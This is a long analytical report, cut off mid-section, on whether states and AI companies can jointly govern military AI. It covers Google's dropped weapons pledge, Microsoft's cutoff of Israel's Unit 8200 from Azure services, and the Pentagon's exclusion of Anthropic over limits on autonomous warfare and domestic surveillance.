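# Can states and companies jointly govern military AI?

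## Why companies hold the know-how, and what a shared regime would have to do

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by or for armed forces, for work that ranges from scheduling supplies to choosing targets. Private companies build most of it, but treaties bind states, and states are legally responsible for what their forces do. So the officials who write the rules and the engineers who understand the systems mostly work in different organisations, under different incentives. Scholars of law and international relations disagree about how much power this gives the companies and whether states can govern the technology without them.

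Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can draft advertisements and summarise intercepted messages without any change to the software. Language models are a poor fit for arms control, which developed around objects that inspectors could count.

### What armed forces use, and who supplies it

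Public argument centres on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm institute for research on arms and conflict, points out that these are a small but important subset of military AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes the wider field. In the 1990s the US military used a tool called DART to plan how to move people and supplies. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched with Google in 2017, used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. Other systems run war games or forecast when equipment will need maintenance.

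Robots are spreading too. The cep think-tank paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites President Zelenskyy's report that Ukrainian forces took an enemy position using only ground robots and drones, and that robots had carried out over 22,000 missions at the front in three months. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and is expected to reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

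Companies are present at every layer of military AI, starting with the chips. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to the US firm Nvidia. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

The next layer after chips is cloud computing, processing power that customers rent in someone else's data centre. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Governments once had a much larger share. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Companies also appear to own most of the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the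 United States back to have computing power at home, according to Epoch AI.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, run on that hardware. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to bring such models into national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026 the Pentagon's internal AI portal offered staff OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

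Data-integration firms and drone makers are two more layers connecting the models to a battlefield. Data-integration firms write the software that joins separate sources into one picture. Palantir, the best-known of them, took over Maven, and Ukraine used another Palantir product to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. Drones come from traditional arms makers and commercial manufacturers. US government agencies widely used drones from DJI, a Chinese company, before Washington began to see them as a security risk, as Johansen and Kruck (2025) recount in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*.

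The Stanford chapter has the best available count of who builds models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%), and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12, China's Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5. The Pentagon's four suppliers of July 2025 account for 43 of the 95. The chapter counts 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, while Stanford HAI's web summary counts 59 and 35, which is nearly the same ratio. The list is hand-curated and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these numbers are a proxy for frontier development and probably understate the concentration at the very top.

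### What a government can buy, copy or compel

"Companies have the know-how" runs together several things that a government can get hold of with very different degrees of ease.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. This makes weights the easiest form of know-how to copy, lawfully or by theft, and a law could in principle order a company to hand them over. Some developers publish their weights, but more often customers buy access to the model. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface to their own servers, which lets customers send requests without ever holding the weights. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, and a government that has only the weights can run a model but cannot rebuild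 it or produce its successor.

Engineering skill lies in people and in teams that have worked together, so governments cannot copy it. They can hire some of these people, as the US Army did when it appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new unit called Detachment 201, but they have struggled to outbid the private sector for talent. They can also pay companies for their engineers' time. Compulsion is a poor way to obtain this skill. Chinese law obliges domestic companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, which Mishra and colleagues think could speed the flow of frontier research into the armed forces. Such an order will produce documents and access, but it is much less clear that it will produce an engineer's best ideas.

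Test results record what a model did under stated conditions, such as how often it erred, what it refused, and how easily a tester could trick it. A buyer can demand them by contract. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates that require vendors of language models to document their products, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which draws on trade-press coverage. The templates serve a narrow purpose, enforcing the Trump administration's rules on political neutrality in AI. According to the guidance, the information available will depend on the contractor's relationship with the model's developer. A reseller, for example, can't hand over information the developer never gave it. Governments can also run their own tests if they have access. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for testing by the National Security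 Agency, but companies may decline it.

Knowledge of failures is the hardest to obtain: the odd behaviour that one customer reported, the fix that did not hold, the training run that went wrong for reasons nobody quite understood. Much of this is never written down. A buyer can't ask about a fault it hasn't heard of, and a company that volunteers one risks lawsuits and lost contracts. The military also holds some of this knowledge, because a developer may see little of how its model performs on a classified network. Neither purchase nor seizure solves that, so both sides would have to report to each other repeatedly, with some protection for whoever reports. Outsiders learn even less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's dealings with the four developers using records that Biddle's news site, The Intercept, had sued to obtain.

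### The competence–control trade-off

Johansen and Kruck, two political scientists in Munich, offer a theory of why states handle this dependence so unsteadily. They argue that highly competent agents are hard to control, and that controlling them tends to damage the competence that made them worth hiring. A state that relies on private experts for military AI worries about shirking and slippage. Shirking is subpar effort, as when a company declines to develop what the armed forces want. Slippage occurs when a company develops or uses technology in ways the state does not want, which includes letting it spread to rivals. Strict oversight reduces both risks, but it also reduces speed and independent expertise, so the state faces a competence–control trade-off.

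Two drivers determine how sharp the trade-off is. The first is technological change, which is strong when innovation is fast and disruptive. It pushes a state to leave companies alone, because officials cannot keep up. The second is geopolitical competition, which is strong when rivals are close in military power and see each other as threats. It pushes a state to take charge. Each driver can be moderate or strong, which gives four combinations, and each corresponds to a mode of control in the theory. Johansen and Kruck then match the modes to four periods of US policy on autonomous weapons.

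| Mode of control | What the state does | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | US period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own resources with those of private experts | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Endorses voluntary codes, writes few contract terms, does not enforce | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds expertise in-house so that it can do without companies | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
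| Hard regulation | Buys from companies under binding rules, with monitoring and sanctions | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI research was only just recovering from a slump. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, drove the work together with academics and companies. Results were mixed, and the military abandoned an early project for a fully autonomous loitering weapon. AI development then sped up, and the yearly number of AI patents worldwide almost tripled between 2000 and 2010. Companies took the lead, and the government mostly let them write their own principles. The drawbacks showed in the Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles with Boeing as main contractor. The Army restructured the programme several times before it was cancelled, and evaluators noted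 how hard oversight becomes when the government has fewer skilled people than the contractor.

By 2015 the US lead over China in military spending had shrunk to a factor of 3.7, and officials spoke of a new "Sputnik moment". The Pentagon invested in its own laboratories and in 2018 set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. These efforts also disappointed. Staff lacked expertise, the new bodies had unclear mandates, and a Navy programme for a combat drone produced a refuelling aircraft instead. In the early 2020s both drivers were strong. AI patents rose by 62.7% from 2021 to 2022. Washington spent more on contractors and restricted them more tightly through vetted lists of approved drones, a ban on government purchases of Chinese drones, and limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

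The theory holds up well against the obvious rival explanation, party politics. Hands-off treatment of industry began under George W. Bush and continued through Barack Obama's first term. The in-house effort peaked under Donald Trump, a Republican, though party ideology would predict the reverse.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Each of the four combinations of drivers occurs in only one of the four periods, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two drivers from those of everything else that changed between decades. The argument therefore has to rest on the officials' stated reasons that Johansen and Kruck collect. Their coding of technological change in the late 2010s as moderate, largely because patenting levelled off, is also debatable. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. If that counts as a disruptive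 breakthrough, both drivers were strong in that period, and the theory would predict hard regulation a few years too early.

Johansen and Kruck acknowledge that their study covers only one country and one kind of weapon. They expect similar patterns in India, Israel and Britain, and some version of the trade-off in China, but they have not tested this. Autonomous weapons may also be unrepresentative, because drones have far fewer civilian customers than chatbots, and a company with many other customers can more easily refuse the military. The study also does not cover the years since 2025. In that time the Trump administration has cut back general regulation of AI, which fits the theory badly, but it has also become a stricter customer, imposing mandatory contract language and excluding one major supplier, which fits rather well.

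The theory is discouraging for anyone who hopes states and companies can share responsibility. It predicts collaborative capacity-building, the mode closest to a partnership, only when technology and rivalry are both moderate, and in 2026 neither is moderate.

### Companies as designers, states as gatekeepers

Johansen and Kruck describe control as something states exert over companies. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, whose work on the European Union they cite, describe influence in the other direction. Companies enter EU policy on military AI by the front door when officials appoint them to expert panels, and by the back door through product design. The EU is then both a rule-maker and a rule-taker, because companies' design choices settle questions that its officials have not yet addressed.

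Language models are a clear example of the back door. The developer decides in training which requests the model will refuse, what it does by default and how it presents alternatives. An officer then picks from the options on the screen. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that keeping a person "in the loop" is fragile protection when an outside supplier controls the options, refusals and defaults. The Pentagon evidently cares about this, since it asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request supports Bode and Huelss, because the Pentagon would have had no reason to make it if refusals didn't matter. It also weakens their case a little, because a large enough customer can ask for a different design.

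In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Daugirdas, a law professor at the University of Michigan, takes the opposing view. She argues that private actors take part in global governance only when states let them, and that states can withdraw that permission. She grants that access has grown widely. By one estimate, 56% of international organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90% did two decades later. But she finds that states have repeatedly reasserted control. After more than a hundred countries adopted accounting standards from a private board, critics attacked the board's lack of accountability, and a state-controlled body now monitors it. After the Gates Foundation became the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization, developing countries led a push for rules on how the organisation deals with private actors. Her AI example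 is the Pentagon's 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of the limits the company placed on military use.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at AI forums. Companies and civil society attend most of them, but states set the agenda, negotiate the text and lead its implementation. When the Council of Europe drafted its AI convention, companies and campaigners contributed to the early work. The states then negotiated the most sensitive part in closed sessions, at the request of the United States.

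Daugirdas and Natorski are persuasive about who gets to take part. Bode and Huelss address what the product does once a ministry has bought it, which a state may fail to control even if it decides who takes part. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. It could do so because other developers were willing to supply it, but it takes on their design choices along with their models. Had every frontier developer insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon could not have shut them out without losing access to frontier models. No group of suppliers has tried this, so the outcome is a guess.

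Even if companies could control military AI, that would not obviously be better. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, and objects that the document's authority rests on corporate judgment, with no democratic body behind it. It also concedes that even the most principled corporate document cannot constrain state power. OpenAI disclaims such control in its July 2026 principles, which give companies the role of helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

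### What sharing would mean

In international relations, a regime is a set of rules for one area, together with the bodies that make, monitor and enforce them. A multi-stakeholder regime gives companies, civil society or researchers a recognised role alongside states. A regime can meet this definition merely by accrediting companies to attend meetings and letting them speak.

Shared ownership also requires each group to help decide the rules, pay part of the cost and answer for breaches. The parties jointly own the regime, but not necessarily the technology. A government could nationalise an AI laboratory, hold every model weight and still write the rules alone. Companies could keep all their weights and patents while voting on standards, paying for inspections and accepting penalties. Some proposals would put the technology under joint ownership too, but a shared regime does not require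 that.

A shared regime also needs a stated purpose, because accountability at home and peace abroad are different goals. Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to strike first or to rush an arms build-up. Military AI can weaken it in at least two ways. Faster decisions leave less time for diplomacy in a crisis, and fear of a rival's progress encourages a build-up. A regime might make one country's suppliers act responsibly without improving strategic stability if a rival country stays outside it.

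Five questions test how far an arrangement gets towards shared ownership, and whether it could serve that purpose.

1. **Who takes part?** A company outside the regime has no duties under it, and a state outside can shelter such companies.
2. **Who decides?** Attendance is a poor guide to influence, as the closed negotiation of the Council of Europe convention illustrates.
3. **Does the regime get at what companies know?** Without test results and records of failure, its rules will address the dangers that officials happen to have heard of.
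4. **What happens to those who break the rules?** If a breach costs nothing, a careful company loses contracts to a careless one.
5. **Are rivals and substitute suppliers covered?** A limit that one developer keeps has little effect when the customer can buy from the next, and a state will not hold for long to limits that its adversary escapes.

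## Google and Microsoft set their own limits on military use

A company that sells AI to armed forces can limit how they use it even where no law does. It can write a usage policy, which contractually limits how customers use a product, or publish principles about the work it will take on. Google published principles in 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract, and deleted the part about weapons in 2025. Later that year, Microsoft enforced its usage policy against an Israeli intelligence unit by cutting off the unit's access to some services.

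### Google's excluded uses, 2018 to 2025

Google's limits grew out of its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-recognition programme. In 2018 Google employees revolted against the contract, and the company did not renew it, though Maven continued under Palantir. Google also promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by a US privacy group.

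Google's AI Principles of June 2018 included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons, according to screenshots of the page described in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (TRT World, 2025).

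These limits still allowed Google to sell armed forces tools for communications, logistics or medicine. By November 2021, Wired was reporting that the company had moved closer to the Pentagon again. The Office of Senator Markey later cited the article in a letter to Google. Also in 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that also serves military units.

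Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep projects in line with goals that include international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, published a blog post the same day giving three reasons for updating the principles. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, quotes them as saying that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. They also pointed to global competition over AI, according to The Verge. Finally, they argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work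 together. The post did not mention the promises Google had just dropped, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

Rapid change is a poor reason to delete a list of excluded uses rather than revise it. If Google had learned more about what AI weapons look like, it could have defined them more precisely. The argument from competition is better, because a company that keeps to a limit its rivals ignore may lose business without preventing anything. But Google could have made that argument in 2018 too, when the Pentagon was already worried about China. Fortune also points out that the revision came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that politics played some part.

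The change made Google's conduct harder to judge from outside. Under the old text, anyone who learned that Google was building a weapon could show that it had broken its commitment, but now a critic has to show that the oversight was not "appropriate", and Google decides what that means. Senator Markey's office similarly complained that Google's blog post was vague.

### Google's models on classified networks

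On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's contract lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose but bars domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and target selection without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to the BBC's account, as relayed by Dennis in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (2026).

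Google still has limits, and they cover roughly the same subjects as the 2018 list, but they are much looser. The old list excluded weapons outright, while the contract allows them if the oversight is good enough. The word "domestic" also leaves out people in other countries, who are the usual subjects of military intelligence.

Google's staff objected again in April, when about 600 employees signed a petition asking the company to stay out of classified military work. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. A research scientist who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind resigned in June and wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. More researchers left in October, including Andreas Kirsch, who argues that current models are not robust enough for classified military use and that Google can do little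 to monitor what happens after delivery. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, named the company's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries as her main reason for leaving.

According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process under its acceptable use policies and AI principles. It also said that employees can raise concerns without retaliation.

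The public record doesn't establish why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026, but two things had changed. Google no longer had a published promise that its employees could hold it to. It also had several competitors willing to sell frontier models to the Pentagon, which had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that it would be irresponsible for the United States to hold back while its adversaries press ahead. He concedes that AI creates a real risk of intelligence failures and says that safeguards generally slow progress. Chell has a commercial interest in this debate because he sells drones with AI guidance, but he is right that careful suppliers face pressure when customers compare them with less careful ones.

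### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to SecurityWeek, internal Microsoft data linked several subscriptions for Azure, the company's cloud service, to Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts and analyses communications.

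Microsoft (2025) answered in May with a public statement. It had run an internal review, hired an outside firm and interviewed dozens of employees. It found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. It had also given limited emergency help to rescue hostages after the October attack, approving some requests and refusing others.

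On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources told the reporters that the unit turned to Microsoft because its own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Some sources in the unit claimed that colleagues had used the recordings to blackmail or detain people, or to justify killing them afterwards. Microsoft said at the time that it had "no information" about the kind of data stored, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

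Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it disabled certain subscriptions, among them cloud storage and AI services.

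Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the military kept access to the company's other services. Even so, Microsoft's decision was the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began, according to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

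By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August report. Intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about the plan, so it is unclear whether the recordings ended up there. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data and that the cutoff did no operational damage.

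Microsoft continued to investigate its Israeli branch. The head of the branch left in May 2026, along with several managers responsible for governance, after claims that they had not been fully open with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The inquiry ended in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged and announced five steps. Microsoft will tighten its review of national security contracts before signing them, re-examine how it oversees employees' security clearances abroad, revisit its policies when circumstances change, and give employees more guidance. It has also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously.

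### What prompts a company to act

Employees, journalists and investors all pressed Microsoft, but only the Guardian's report led to a cutoff. Employees had warned of the same risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting a shareholder proposal. They disrupted the company's developer conference in May 2025, and protesters later got into Smith's office. Microsoft fired four workers who had joined protests. The review that followed the early complaints cleared the military.

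Embarrassment is part of the explanation, but the journalists also had better information. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting because its sources outside Microsoft knew things the company could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Managers probably already know that protesting staff are unhappy, but a report that names the unit, the country and the amount of storage shows them where to look.

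Investors have had less effect so far. A proposal asking Microsoft to report on whether its checks catch misuse by customers won just over 26% of the vote in 2025. Its supporters resubmitted it for the annual meeting of 8 December 2026 with the backing of more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million but still a tiny stake in Microsoft.

The law also influenced Microsoft's decision, although no law required it to cut the unit off. Some of the data was stored in Europe, where privacy rules are strict, and Globes reports that Microsoft feared legal and regulatory trouble there. A supplier with the same customer but no European servers might well have done nothing, so it is hard to tell how much of Microsoft's restraint was voluntary.

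### What a supplier can see

How much a supplier knows depends on where its product runs. When a customer uses the supplier's own cloud, the supplier can at least see which services the customer buys, how much storage it uses and in which country. The law firm Covington worked from such records, along with internal documents and messages, but neither it nor Microsoft opened the ministry's files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the inquiry therefore did not establish exactly what the military had stored or how it had used it. The investors also complain that Microsoft has never explained whether the recordings informed targeting decisions in Gaza.

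In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence of harm. In the same statement, it admitted that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's Ministry of Defense does on other companies' clouds. The finding was weak because much of the evidence would have been in places where Microsoft could not look.

Classified networks are even harder to monitor because they have no connection to the public internet. The researchers who left Google say the company has limited visibility into what happens on these networks and no clear power to stop a particular use. If the researchers are right, Google's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depend on the Pentagon to report its own breaches. Leaks could help, as they did with Unit 8200, but people who leak classified information risk prison.

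Suppliers do not see everything militaries do with their products, partly because of technical limits and partly by choice. A supplier cannot monitor a disconnected network from its own offices, whatever the contract says. Microsoft said it did not read the ministry's files on its own cloud because it had promised privacy. It makes the same promise to hospitals and newspapers, which have good reason to want it kept. A contract could make an exception by letting an independent auditor inspect files when there is specific evidence of abuse. Microsoft's five steps include no such provision and rely instead on better checks before a sale and on employees speaking up afterwards.

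Employees may be the more useful of these, because Microsoft staff in Israel with security clearances may have known things that headquarters did not. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the investigation also looked at whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military.

### Where the work goes after a refusal

Maven went to Palantir, and Unit 8200 planned to move to Amazon. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported at the time that the military had no easy alternative, because it would have to transfer vast amounts of data, adapt to a new platform and retrain people, possibly over months. But Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units had already moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Microsoft was left mainly with simple products such as office software.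 The ministry's contract was up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

Microsoft therefore seems to have lost business and delayed its customer. Its refusal was only one cause of the lost business, because Israel had awarded the Nimbus contract to Amazon and Google in 2021 and was already encouraging public bodies to switch.

*Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes leaked Israeli government documents on the Nimbus terms. Israeli officials feared that employees, shareholders or activists might push the companies into withdrawing. According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and they face financial penalties and legal action if they try. The government may use any service that Israeli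 law permits, as long as it doesn't infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google disputes this and insists that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. If the documents are accurate, though, Google gave up the power to enforce its own limits against this customer in 2021, nearly four years before it deleted the list of excluded uses published on its website.

A company's refusal can still achieve something when the work moves to another supplier. Microsoft's cutoff confirmed part of the Guardian's story, which the Israeli military had good reason to play down. It also warned the next supplier, so Amazon can hardly plead ignorance, even though it told the Guardian that it cannot see what customers run on its cloud.

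Neither company was obliged to limit military use, so either can easily withdraw its limits. Google needed no one's consent to delete its list, and it faced no penalty. A usage policy is firmer than a set of principles because it gives the supplier contractual grounds to cut off a customer. But the policy binds only the customer. The supplier can still ignore violations or weaken the terms of later contracts, and a new chief executive or a bad year could be enough to make it do so.

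### Whether companies should make these choices

The democratic objection to Microsoft's decision is that a government answers to voters and courts for how it defends the country, while a foreign company answers to neither. If a firm can switch off an intelligence programme in wartime, it is making security policy without having to live with the results. Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, adds that it's unclear how far such a power would extend. A company that objects to surveillance on its cloud might also object to the same agency's use of Word, Excel or Windows.

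Smith answered that Microsoft is a company, "not a government or a country", and like any other company it decides what to sell and to whom. On this view, a refusal to sell imposes nothing on anyone, because the government can buy elsewhere or build its own system. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), goes further and treats restraint as a duty. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies have to take particular care in conflict zones, whatever their customers' governments permit.

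Smith's answer is most convincing when the customer has alternatives, which is also when a refusal changes least. If Microsoft had been the only company able to store those calls, declining to sell would have ended the programme, and the claim that it was merely choosing its customers would have been hard to take seriously. Pulling out of a contract can disrupt the customer more than turning it down at the start, because an army may lose access to data it relies on. Berger thinks suppliers must be extraordinarily cautious about pulling out, since security agencies may otherwise stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones.

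The democratic objection also depends on someone accountable checking the programme, and Berger doubts that anyone is. Courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security, and Unit 8200 had a strong incentive to collect more after heavy criticism for failing to foresee the October attack. The Palestinians whose calls it recorded in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israel's national elections, so appealing to Israel's voters is a weak defence of the recording.

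A software company is not necessarily a good judge of intelligence work. Berger proposes that companies publish clear policies on what their products may and may not do. He also suggests that US lawmakers could consider whether the federal government should have a say when a supplier cuts off a security agency, but warns that the government might use that role to impose hasty restrictions on the companies.

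## The Pentagon excludes Anthropic over two limits on use

Microsoft lost some business when it enforced its limits against the Israeli military, but no government punished it for having them. Anthropic fared worse after it refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite results.

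### From a contract to an ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of the history, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited the two disputed uses. While both limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

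The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

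Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He presented both limits as conclusions from Anthropic's testing and said he was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

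Michael describes the talks differently. According to his court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, this was a terrible offer, because an officer can't wait on the phone for a supplier's permission during an attack. It also made it easy to portray Anthropic as wanting a veto.

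Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence. The threats contradict each other, because the designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that it is too important to do without.

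Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As worded, his order also covered a contractor's purely civilian purchases.

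The formal designations came on 3 March under two laws, but the talks had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What directive 3000.09 already requires

Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare overlaps with an existing Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before releasing a weapon may have exercised enough judgment.

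The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces field them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

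If these reviews work, they should catch the unreliability that worries Anthropic, so its limit adds little. The limit matters if officials waive the review, lower the standard or misjudge a model they don't understand well. The department can also rewrite the directive, which is its own policy and gives suppliers no right to see the test results or object to them.

No equivalent single rule governs domestic surveillance. The Constitution and several statutes restrict what agencies may collect about Americans, but an agency can lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers. A language model can assemble millions of these records into profiles at a much lower cost than lawmakers anticipated. An "all lawful uses" standard would permit this unless another rule forbids it.

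### What the rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic on 27 February, and published extracts the next day. Under the published terms, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an added term in early March prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of US persons.

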